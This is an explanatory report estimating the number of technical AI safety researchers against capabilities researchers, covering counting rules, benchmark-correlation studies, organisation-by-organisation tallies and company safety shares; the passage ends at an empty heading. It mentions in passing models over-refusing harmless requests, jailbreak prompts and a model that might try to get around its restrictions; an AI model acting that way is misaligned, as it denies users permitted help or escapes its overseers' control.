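# Size of the AI safety research workforce compared with the capabilities workforce

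## What is compared and who counts

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, while capabilities research aims to make them more powerful. Published counts put the number of technical safety researchers worldwide between the high hundreds and the low thousands, and the number of capabilities researchers at tens to hundreds of times that, depending on who is counted in each group.

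Such figures come from several sources. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, estimates the size of the AI safety field to judge how neglected the problem is. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, tracks who publishes what in AI research. Independent researchers sort conference papers by topic to help others decide what to fund or work on.

A safety researcher mainly does technical research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. This covers alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and evaluation for danger (testing, for example, whether a model could help someone build a weapon). A capabilities researcher mainly works on making AI systems able to do more, or do it more cheaply. Cutting costs counts because a company that saves on training can train a larger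 model for the same money. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's statement of its research strategy, also counts efficiency work as capabilities research.

Non-technical safety work means policy, governance, advocacy and field-building (recruiting and training newcomers) aimed at AI risk. It should be counted separately from technical work because someone who drafts treaties cannot do the job of someone who studies the inner workings of neural networks. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time, so two people working half time make one FTE. A frontier company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains AI models at or near the most capable level. These companies employ safety researchers, capabilities researchers and many people who are neither, such as lawyers and salespeople, so a company's total staff overstates its number of capabilities researchers.

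### A rule for sorting the work

ETO's staff found no authoritative definition of AI safety research when they began to track it, so they wrote their own, published in *How we define AI safety*. It covers research on making AI systems do their intended job with "minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. This includes work on preventing self-driving cars from hitting people and credit models from discriminating. Two of ETO's conditions are worth keeping even in a much narrower count. Safety has to be the main subject of the work, and the link to safety has to be direct. An article on improving accuracy in general does not qualify, even though more accurate systems make fewer mistakes.

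To count the people who work on serious harm, a counter can classify research one project at a time. The researchers' hours count as safety work if they can name a serious harm they are trying to prevent or detect, and if the project would still be worth its cost even if it left the model no more useful and no cheaper to run. If the project would lose its point without the gain in usefulness, the hours count as capabilities work, whatever other good it does. Work that is not research counts as neither. Where informed people would disagree, the counter includes the hours in a high estimate and excludes them from a low one. In a head count, each person goes in the category that takes up more than half of their hours. In a count of FTEs, the counter splits the hours between categories.

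### Hard cases

People in the field have argued for years over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) counts as safety research. In RLHF, raters compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they like. This made models both safer and more useful. Anthropic holds that developing RLHF was safety research. The company's later methods depended on it, including Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers against written principles, and a more honest model is also a better assistant for further safety work. The argument on the other side is that raters like clever answers, so training for their approval partly trains for cleverness, and a better product brings in money for the next, larger model. The rule classifies RLHF work by project. It counts the work of a team that wanted to find out whether human judgement could steer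 a model, and where it would fail, but not the work of a team that tunes this year's release to win more votes from users, though the code may be nearly the same.

Interpretability research can serve both safety and capabilities. Looking inside a model could help detect a dangerous aim that its answers don't reveal. But understanding a network better may also help people improve it, and engineers can use the same tools to repair a training run that has nothing to do with safety. Whether interpretability counts as safety research makes a large difference to the total. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. Interpretability was the largest safety topic, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers (28%). The paper puts explainable AI in a separate class with reliability, whereas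 ETO counts explainability as safety. Under this report's rule, interpretability counts where the researchers want to find or rule out a dangerous trait, which probably covers most of the interpretability work that safety teams do.

Inventing filters against misuse and trying to break them counts as safety research, but running them is operations. Such a filter stops a model from answering, for example, a request for help with a nerve agent. There is reason to count work on filters because they add nothing to what the model can do, and the developer accepts that they block some harmless requests by mistake. But the daily work of running them consists of reviewing flagged accounts and adjusting thresholds, often for spam or for content that would merely embarrass the company.

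Computer security at a frontier company protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies the weights can strip out the safeguards, so good security arguably has to come before most other precautions. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, treats AI safety as an extension of ordinary technological safety and cybersecurity as an increasingly recognised part of it. But banks employ similar people for the same tasks, and the company would guard the weights anyway as a trade secret. Much of this work would pass the two questions in the rule, but it isn't research, except for the study of how to contain a model that might itself try to get around its restrictions. Security staff fit better on a separate line for supporting roles. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* (2022) has such a line, but its 90%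 range of 2 to 2,357 FTEs is too wide to be informative.

Tests for dangerous abilities measure capability, and the argument against counting them as safety work is that a good test of hacking skill also gives a developer something to train towards. The argument for counting them depends on how people use the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) separates "diagnostic" benchmarks, which show whether a model has crossed some threshold, from "hill-climbing" benchmarks, on which researchers try to raise the score. A test used to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release is diagnostic, so the people who build it are safety researchers.

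The total depends most on whether fairness and ethics research counts as safety research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by keyword and found that 44.6% were purely about safety, 45.9% purely about ethics and 9.5% mixed. Counting all of these papers instead of only the pure safety ones would more than double the size of the field.

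Silva and Oduro (2026) argue in *Whose Safety?* that leaving out fairness and ethics work is a decision about whose harm counts as catastrophe. Of the 2,182 safety papers in their study, 8 mention race. This is partly because the classifier had to give each paper exactly one label and discrimination fell under ethics, but the argument does not depend on the number. A project on biased medical software names a harm and would be worth doing even if it made the software no more useful to its seller, so it passes both questions unless "serious" means catastrophic. Whether it means that is a value judgement, which closer reading of the papers cannot settle. The practical course is to count fairness and ethics work on a separate line, so that readers can include or exclude it. 80,000 Hours excluded it as indirect work.

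### Sorting by employer or by stated purpose

Few people who estimate the size of these workforces can inspect projects one at a time, so most count something easier to observe. The easiest method is to list safety organisations and add up their staff. Anyone can check such a list, but it includes accountants at safety nonprofits and misses professors who work on safety in ordinary computer science departments. The method doesn't work for frontier companies, because they employ both safety and capabilities researchers.

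Many safety researchers work outside the listed employers, and a list of this kind would now miss most conference safety papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* also reports a search of the full text of these papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. The search found a link in 5 of 9 papers in 2019 and in 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. It misses perhaps a tenth of affiliations, too few to change the result much. It is less certain that the other 804 papers all concern serious harm, because the classifier also included narrow topics only loosely related to it.

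A counter can instead go by what researchers say their work is for, which makes it possible to classify teams within a single company. Anthropic describes its interpretability team's work as a foundation for AI safety, and its Frontier Red Team as testing the full extent of what its models can do. Someone who knew only the second description might well take that team for a capabilities group. Stated purpose also misses people who do the same work for other reasons. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours estimate objected that many researchers outside the count do work "technically indistinguishable" from that of the people in it, and that drawing the line at all fosters an us-versus-them attitude. This is a good objection to sorting people by motive, but a weaker one to sorting projects by the problem they address, because that method can count researchers who have never worried about catastrophe.

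The opposite error is to trust a safety label that someone had a reason to apply. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways this happens: companies present capability gains as safety progress to improve their image, applicants word proposals to please safety funders, and readers assume that anything a safety team publishes is safety research.

### Sorting by effect

Ren and colleagues proposed measuring whether models score better on a "safety" benchmark merely because they are more capable, instead of relying on the benchmark's label. If so, higher scores are not evidence of separate progress on safety.

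The study started with scores on twelve capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The scores form a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and every column is rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis finds PC₁, the weighting of the columns along which the models differ most. The capabilities score of model *i* is then (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ. For the 26 chat models tested, this score captured about 71% of the variation across the twelve benchmarks. The study then ranked the models by capabilities score and by a safety benchmark, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

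Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. A higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
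| Expert questions, for research on supervising stronger models | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat safeguards) | three sets of attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

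Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Whether a benchmark did could depend on small choices of measurement. For example, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had a correlation with accuracy of 0.95 under one common formula and 0.20 under another.

In the hard cases, the results support suspicion of work that only raises human preference scores, and they support counting research on resistance to misuse. The strongly negative figures for weapons knowledge are weaker evidence than they seem, because models score lower the more they know, and more capable models know more. Bias research does well on the effect test, so anyone who leaves it out of a safety count needs a reason based on the kind of harm it addresses. Interpretability, the largest topic in the conference papers, has no result because it lacks established benchmarks,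 so the method cannot show whether to count it.

A commenter on the post by adamk and colleagues pointed out that newer models are more capable and have also had more safety work done on them, so either could explain a correlation. One author agreed that the figures depend on the models and benchmarks chosen and do not show an intrinsic or causal link.

Later studies of the same question make the answers look less stable. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They also found that some safety benchmarks, including those for ethics and unsafe behaviour, correlated more strongly with capability than with one another. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they refuse harmless ones stood apart from the rest, and models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other. Benchmarks with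 the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently. If two tests of "bias" rank models differently, someone counting safety researchers can learn about one of those tests from its correlation with capability, but not much about bias research.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. Its headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with a standard test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of only 0.16 with that test, down from 0.85 when the sample was nine models. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and another of the benchmarks, with a correlation of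 −0.64 across seven models, disappeared when the sample grew to 18. The original study used more models than that, but its individual figures should still be treated as imprecise.

So the effect of research is more useful for checking a doubtful category than for counting people. The correlations describe benchmarks, and nobody has a comparable measure of how one researcher's year of work affected capability and safety.

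### What to write down before counting

The comparison starts with a written definition that settles the hard cases. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with an American author for 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The conference study found 2,328 safety papers over a longer period. ETO searches far more literature and uses a far broader definition, but the totals alone do not show how much each contributes to the gap.

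A count also needs the date it describes, which may not be the date of publication. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of those accepted at the three conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, so a figure a few years old can be far too low for the present. An estimate can also rise without any growth in the field. In December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised its estimate from 300 to 400 FTEs and attributed the change to a better estimate rather than to growth, so plotting the two figures as a trend would wrongly show the field growing by a third.

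Researchers can count people, full-time equivalents (FTEs) or papers, and they have to say whether they include people who are still learning. 80,000 Hours excluded them. That choice now determines whether to count people on fellowships, which are paid training programmes lasting weeks or months in which newcomers do safety research under a mentor.

The last choice is which institutions to cover, and they should be named where possible. Tsinghua University in Beijing has 588 articles in ETO's broad count, second only to Carnegie Mellon's 646, but a list of English-speaking nonprofits and companies would omit it. All these choices have to be the same on both sides of the comparison. Counting only full-time specialists as safety researchers, but every engineer at a frontier company as a capabilities researcher, will produce a very large ratio because of the definitions alone.

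## Counting safety researchers organisation by organisation

The usual way to count safety researchers is to list the organisations they work for, estimate the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each one and add them up. Including each organisation's founding date makes it possible to fit a growth curve and project future totals. Most of the error comes from gaps in the list and from guesses about how many people at each organisation do safety research.

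### An average of three estimates

In January 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* estimated that about 400 people (90% interval 200 to 1,000) were working directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, such as human extinction. About three quarters of them did technical research, and roughly 800 more people worked in supporting roles.

The estimate combined three others. One used AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. Another adapted an estimate by Gavin Leech, which included a share of all academic computer science. The third was Stephen McAleese's 2022 count, which he made by listing organisations.

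| Starting point | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
| Leech | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese, 2022 | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 |

A geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so the technical figure is (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312. The ordinary average would be 348, because it gives more weight to Leech's high figure. Adding 107 to 312 gives 419, which rounds to the published 400. The technical figure is 74% of the unrounded total. To combine the intervals, 80,000 Hours assumed that each estimate was approximately lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits a quantity that people tend to misjudge by a factor, such as two, rather than by a fixed number of people.

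To estimate the number of people in supporting roles, 80,000 Hours calculated the average ratio of all staff to researchers across the organisations with enough data in AI Watch, then applied it to the whole field.

The three starting estimates differ mostly in how they count academics. Leech's technical figure, the only one meant to include relevant research across universities, is more than twice as high as either of the others. A list of organisations can miss most of that research, and every later count has the same problem.

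The count took about two days. Its author thought that more work would not change anyone's decisions, because the field is very neglected whether it has 300 people or 400. That is reasonable for someone choosing a career, but less helpful for someone calculating a growth rate or a ratio to the capabilities workforce, because an error of a third in the count carries over into the result.

### McAleese's list for 2025

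*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which McAleese published in September 2025, updated his earlier count to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100.

He searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that browses the web and writes reports. He also had data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a fellowship programme. He then checked the organisations' websites, team pages, LinkedIn entries and publications. He described his final figure for each organisation as "an intuitive guess based on this information".

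The first version of the technical table listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. After a commenter noticed, McAleese replaced the two rows with a single row of 30. The rows now add up to 629 FTEs. Three of the organisations closed in 2024, and excluding their 25 FTEs gives 604, which is the better total. The published table still shows the old sum of 645, which is 41 too high.

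More than half of the organisations have five FTEs or fewer. The eight largest account for 250 of the 604 FTEs, led by the UK's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40 and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, with 31. A mistake about one of these affects the total more than leaving out several small groups.

McAleese's non-technical total needs more caution, because its rise from about 100 people in 2022 to 500 is poor evidence of growth. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 FTEs in the published table. Either those organisations nearly tripled in size or, more likely, McAleese started counting their staff more generously.

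### Who is missing and who is counted too fully

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, commented on McAleese's Effective Altruism Forum post that McAleese had counted "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". Many academics work almost entirely on safety without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. The list also includes some staff who don't do safety research, but the critic expected the omissions to be the larger error. McAleese agreed that he was using employment at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. He gave the example of someone who divides their time between ordinary language model research and new alignment methods, and who would not be counted.

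University groups make up about 131 of the 604 FTEs. This is probably a large undercount, because 804 conference safety papers from 2026 have no visible link to a known safety organisation, programme or funder. Even if half of those papers are only loosely related to serious harm, the rest are the work of several hundred people.

The sizes of listed groups can be wrong too. The same critic put CHAI at about 18 technical FTEs, compared with 10 in the table. Another commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. The four company teams in the table total 90. McAleese accepted that he might be underestimating them, since he had worked partly from published research agendas and counted only teams that work on safety full time.

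Overcounts are mostly on the non-technical side. McAleese counted 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, which studies AI ethics and the humanities as well as catastrophic risk. Someone who works there guessed that perhaps a quarter of them were relevant, and expected the same of other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute (15 FTEs). Counting only a quarter of the FTEs at these two institutes would lower the total by about 30.

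The technical table has a smaller problem of the same kind. It includes 48 FTEs at MATS, the London Initiative for AI Safety and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. These organisations spend much of their effort training and hosting researchers, which is field-building rather than technical research, so a strict count would leave out most of these FTEs.

### How fast the field is growing

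McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical figures and found that the number of organisations grew by 24% a year and the number of FTEs by 21%. At 21% a year, the number of FTEs doubles about every 3.6 years.

McAleese did not have a head count for each year, so he gave every organisation its present size in every year since its founding. He therefore counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, when the company had only just begun. A commenter who had been in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research anywhere, compared with about 50 on the graph, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Because the assumption raises the figures for early years but not the present one, it makes growth look slower than it was.

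The method also hides when organisations hired their staff. The total rises only when someone founds a new organisation, and an organisation that grows from 5 people to 50 adds all 50 in its first year. Organisations founded in 2023 add 136 FTEs, those founded in 2024 add 83, and those founded in the first nine months of 2025 add 24. One reader thought the curve was levelling off, and McAleese replied that 2025 wasn't over yet. That is true, but the method would produce some levelling off anyway, because new organisations have had little time to hire.

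In his 2022 post McAleese had assumed instead that each organisation starts with one FTE and grows in a straight line. It is possible to apply that assumption to the 2025 list, using the founding years in the table and letting the three closed organisations reach their listed size in the year they closed. The results are very different:

| Basis for the earlier years | 2016 | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year, 2022 to 2025 |
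|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present size ever since founding | 108 | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| One FTE at founding, then a straight line | 34 | 158 | 604 | 56% |
| The count McAleese made in 2022 | – | 300 | 604 | 26% |

The first row reproduces the published rate over a longer period, since going from 108 to 604 in nine years requires growth of 21% a year. Over the last three years it gives only 16%. The straight line errs the other way, implying about 158 technical FTEs in 2022, roughly half of what McAleese counted at the time. He pointed out himself that it fits badly where an organisation hires quickly and then stays the same size.

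The 26% annual growth rate comes from two counts three years apart ((604 ÷ 300)^(1/3) ≈ 1.26) and needs no assumption about how organisations grow. The second list was longer, and some of the people it added had already been working in 2022, which inflates the rate. But McAleese's guesses about large organisations have probably lagged behind their hiring, which would lower it. An annual rate in the low to mid twenties of per cent seems about right for organisations like those he lists.

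Safety research may well be growing faster outside these organisations. In a comment on a 2024 forum question, *What happened to the "only 400 people work in AI safety/governance" number*, McAleese suspected that safety research in academia had grown faster than the new organisations. Conference papers also suggest faster growth outside. Between 2019 and 2026, safety papers linked to these organisations rose from 5 to 150, while those without a link rose from 4 to 804. The starting numbers are tiny, and counting papers is not the same as counting researchers, but the difference is too large to put down to chance.

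### Is the count too low by half?

One commenter on McAleese's post noticed that his figures for past years kept going up. In 2022 he put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, and in 2025 he put it above 100. The commenter suggested that every year McAleese discovers people who had already been working on safety for years and should have been counted. If so, the current count of 604 must also be missing people. Judging by past revisions, the commenter thought the true figure was 50 to 100% higher, which would make it between 906 and 1,208.

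McAleese answered that he had added organisations but had also changed his assumption about how they grow. The table above lets us separate the two changes. With the new list and the old straight-line assumption, the figure for 2016 is about 34, still below 50. The changed assumption is therefore enough to explain the upward revision for 2016, so the revision is not evidence of how many people today's count misses.

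Comparing the two counts for 2022 is a better test. McAleese counted 300 at the time, while the new list and assumption give 386, or 29% more. The longer list added at most this 29%, because the new assumption overstates the 2022 count. Increasing 604 by 29% would give about 780.

The commenter's conclusion could still be right for a different reason. Later lists can include organisations that the counter overlooked, but they still miss academics who never join one. Past revisions therefore can't show how many of these academics there are, and their number has to be estimated separately.

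### Government institutes and China

The AI Security Institute is the largest entry in McAleese's technical table and one of the easiest to check. It reports more than 100 technical staff, twice his figure, and funding of £66 million a year. Hiring since September 2025 may explain some of the difference. The New York Times, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), gave roughly 100 employees in all, which is hard to reconcile with 100 technical staff plus separate teams for policy, operations and strategy. The newspaper may have used the technical figure for the whole institute. At least 100 technical researchers is a fair reading of both sources.

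The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is smaller and will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times. The British institute's £66 million, about $88 million at the article's exchange rate, supports about 100 technical staff as well as grants and other expenses. At the same ratio, $10 million would support roughly 11 technical staff. McAleese counts 10 people at the American center, all as non-technical.

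*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in 10 other countries, including France and Japan. Apart from the American centre, hardly any of these bodies appear in McAleese's tables. Some may have only a few technical staff, and most seem to have no published head count. The tables do include the European Union's AI Office, with 50 FTEs, but list it under non-technical work.

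China is the largest gap in the count. The technical table has one Chinese entry, a group of 10 at Peking University led by Yaodong Yang. The CHAI researcher said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with AI safety in their names. The non-technical table covers China somewhat better, with about 35 FTEs at four organisations.

The real number of Chinese safety researchers must be well above ten. Tsinghua University alone has nearly as many articles as Carnegie Mellon in ETO's count, although that count is broad. Nobody appears to have published a head count of Chinese safety researchers. The best substitute is to estimate the number from papers, which include Chinese authors whether or not anyone has listed their employer.

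### Newer estimates

80,000 Hours has since raised its estimate. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (February 2026), it estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. It also cites McAleese's total of 1,100, which it says may be an undercount because it covers only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* adds that not all of the few thousand work on power-seeking AI, so the estimate also covers misuse and other risks. It includes non-technical work as well.

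The second article also compares the 1,100 with the charity's estimate of 300 for 2022, which the charity raised to 400 before the end of that year. Growth from 300 to 1,100 in three years would be 54% a year, while growth from 400 would be 40%. The way McAleese counted non-technical staff inflates even the lower rate.

Neither article shows how 80,000 Hours arrived at its figure of a few thousand. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the charity, told a reader that it had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) but had not published them. Judging from his own knowledge of the organisations rather than a count, Todd was "pretty confident" that the number of people working on misalignment was in the thousands, not the tens of thousands.

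### A range for December 2026

McAleese's list can still serve as the base for an estimate of technical FTEs if the parts he got wrong are handled separately. Better figures exist for companies and the AI Security Institute, so subtracting his counts for them (90 and 50) from his total of 604 leaves 464 at nonprofits, start-ups and universities.

The low estimate also excludes the 48 at the training and hosting organisations, which leaves 416. Fifteen months of growth at 21% a year (a factor of 1.21^1.25 ≈ 1.27) brings this to about 530. The middle and high estimates keep the 48 and add 8 for CHAI, which makes 472. Growth at 26% a year over the same period (a factor of 1.26^1.25 ≈ 1.33) brings that to about 630.

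Some safety organisations are missing from the list, and one commenter thought there were dozens. The middle estimate adds 20 missing organisations and the high estimate adds 40, assuming each has five FTEs, the median size in McAleese's table.

For companies, the low estimate is his 90 plus growth, or about 110. The high estimate is 300. It comes from the columnist Parmy Olson (2026), who reckoned in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and a large airliner holds about 300. The middle figure of 200 is roughly halfway between the two.

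The low estimate for governments includes only the 100 technical staff in Britain. The middle estimate adds 5 staff in each of 10 other countries, and the high estimate adds 10 in each, which is about as many as the American budget would support.

Researchers outside any listed organisation are the hardest to estimate. Estimating their number from the 804 conference papers with no known link to a listed organisation requires guessing what share of the papers concern serious harm and how much work each one took, including co-authors' time and failed projects. If a quarter of the papers count, at half an FTE each, the estimate is 804 × 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 100. Half of them at one FTE each gives about 400, and three quarters at 1.5 FTE each gives about 900. These estimates include Chinese researchers.

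| Technical safety FTEs, December 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed nonprofits, start-ups and university groups | 530 | 630 | 630 |
| Safety organisations missing from the list | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Companies | 110 | 200 | 300 |
| Government institutes | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Researchers outside listed organisations | 100 | 400 | 900 |
| Total | 840 | 1,480 | 2,230 |

A reasonable estimate is about 1,500 technical FTEs, with a range of roughly 850 to 2,200. The ends of the range assume that every figure in the count is at its lowest or its highest at once, so the true number is more likely to be near the middle. The range is not a statistical interval, and it excludes people on fellowships.

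More than half of the gap between the low and high totals comes from researchers outside listed organisations. Some of them may be counted twice, because the search for known safety organisations could have missed their links to university groups that McAleese lists. This might make the middle total too high by about 100. Missing work that never reaches those three conferences has the opposite effect. Someone with a week to improve the estimate should read a random sample of the 804 papers and ask their authors how they divide their time, instead of looking for more small nonprofits.

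The middle total is about 84% higher than McAleese's 604 would be after the same fifteen months of growth at 26%. The commenter who thought the count was 50 to 100% too low may therefore have been right, but the reason would be unlisted academics, companies and governments rather than the revisions to past years.

McAleese estimated 500 non-technical FTEs. Subtracting 30 for the two broad institutes and applying the same growth gives about 630, a rougher figure than the technical one. The technical and non-technical estimates add up to about 2,100 FTEs, near the bottom of what 80,000 Hours could mean by "a few thousand". A few thousand is therefore a reasonable estimate for everyone who works on these risks, but probably too high for technical safety researchers alone.

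## Estimating the safety share of staff at frontier companies

Frontier companies rarely publish how many of their staff work on safety, so the estimate of 110 to 300 technical safety researchers at companies rests on guesses by outsiders. Researchers can check it by counting staff from outside, classifying what the companies publish, or asking the companies. None of these methods gives a reliable safety share for any one company, and two counts of OpenAI's safety staff differ by a factor of 13.

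### Tallying staff

In March 2026 Olson made what she called "a rough estimate" that about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, worked full time on safety, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of her column. Mentat adds that Olson neither disclosed her counting method nor defined a safety role.

Because "safety staff" is not defined, the 373 could include policy staff and trust and safety staff, who deal with abusive users and content, as well as technical researchers. The tally could also miss people who spend only part of their time on safety, or whose job titles don't identify them as safety staff. OpenAI and Anthropic give many researchers and engineers the title "member of technical staff" whichever team they work in. On balance, 373 probably overstates the number of technical safety researchers at the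 four companies.

The average also hides large differences among the four companies. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post about the column, says OpenAI had about 4,500 employees at the time, so its share would be about 4.4%. If we assume, for illustration, that xAI had 1,000 employees, its share would be 0.2 to 0.3%. Leaving xAI out would raise the average only from 3.4% to 3.7%.

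Subtracting the figures for OpenAI and xAI from 373 leaves about 170 people at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, but the split between the two is not given. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. If those are minimums, Anthropic could have anywhere from 40 to 140 safety staff. Intelligibberish puts Anthropic's total headcount at about 1,500, which would make the safety share between 2.7% and 9.3%. Anthropic's share could therefore be well below OpenAI's or about twice as high. Neither Mentat nor Intelligibberish gives sources for its company figures, so these calculations only illustrate how wide a range is consistent with the average.

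A share can also go out of date within months. In March OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, and Intelligibberish reports that the new hires would mostly go into product development, engineering, research and sales. If OpenAI still had 200 safety staff at that size, their share would drop from 4.4% to 2.5%. To keep it at 4.4%, the company would have to hire about 155 more safety staff.

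Team names are a poor guide to who does what. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which the company disbanded in February 2026, had seven members. Its task was to ensure that OpenAI's work benefits humanity, and OpenAI has other teams for technical alignment research. Intelligibberish cites the team's size as a sign of how few people at OpenAI work on safety, but the size of this one team is very weak evidence of the total.

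### Classifying publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates the safety share of three companies' research from what they publish. A script collected the title and date of each post on OpenAI's and Anthropic's blogs and each paper in Google DeepMind's publications index. It found 59 posts from OpenAI (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose index starts in 2023.

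A language model then read each title and gave probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to 0 or 1, so each item counted either fully as safety research or not at all. The author then fitted a curve made of straight segments to each company's results to estimate how the share had changed over time.

The rounding can distort the result. If the model gave each of ten papers a 40% chance of being about safety, we would expect about four to be safety papers, but this method would count none. Another weakness is that the method uses only titles, which companies choose with an audience in mind.

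OpenAI's safety share rose over the period. Google DeepMind's was lower and rose slightly, while Anthropic's fell. The author thought that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their output at the end of 2025 might rank them equally. People in AI safety usually rank Anthropic first, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied for second. The author called Anthropic's decline "very robust" and concluded that its reputation as the safety company dates mostly from around 2023.

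The data don't support a conclusion that strong. Anthropic's 86 posts come to about 17 a year, so reclassifying one would change a typical year's share by 6 percentage points. OpenAI's 59 posts come to about 6 a year, so reclassifying one would change the share by 17 points. Fitting a curve across several years reduces this noise somewhat, but the companies' confidence intervals still overlap or nearly do.

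The Anthropic sample is also incomplete because the script didn't cover the separate blog where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. At least fifteen safety posts seem to be missing for this reason. If 40% of the 86 posts in the sample were about safety, adding fifteen safety posts would raise the share to 49%. Including the missing posts would also make the decline less steep, because many of them are from 2025.

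Even a complete list of publications would be a biased sample of the companies' work. A company has good reason to keep quiet about a method that makes its models better than a competitor's, and much less reason to hide a new way of detecting deception. Let *s* be the true share of projects that are about safety, *p*ₛ the fraction of safety projects that the company publishes and *p*ₒ the fraction of its other projects that it publishes. Then

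published safety share = *s* *p*ₛ ÷ (*s* *p*ₛ + (1 − *s*) *p*ₒ).

A hypothetical company with 100 projects, 10 of them on safety, has a true safety share of 10%. If it publishes 8 of the safety projects and 9 of the other 90, its published safety share is 8 ÷ 17, or 47%. If it then starts to publicise its products more and publishes 18 of the other 90, the published share drops to 8 ÷ 26, or 31%, although nobody has changed what they work on.

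Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. According to the analysis, the true share might not have changed at all, and the people responsible for capabilities, such as those behind the coding tool Claude Code, might have become more vocal. Publications alone can't settle this because, under the formula, the measured share would fall if Anthropic did proportionally less safety research, but also if it did the same amount and talked more about everything else.

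The bias could run the other way at Google DeepMind, which publishes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its chatbots. Those papers lower its safety share compared with companies that do hardly any such work. Safety researchers there had also told the author that it was harder for them to get resources or permission to publish, which would lower the share further. The author still thought that Google DeepMind's share more accurately reflected how its researchers spend their time than the other two companies' shares did, because an index of papers is more complete than a blog. The index is more complete, but most people who ask for a company's safety share want to know about its work on frontier models, and companies publish little of their capabilities research on those.

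A product announcement also counts the same as a paper that took ten people a year. The author suggested using preprints (papers posted before peer review) instead of blog posts in a later version. Weighting each paper by its number of authors would bring the result closer to a share of staff, but would still miss work that a company keeps secret.

### Asking the companies

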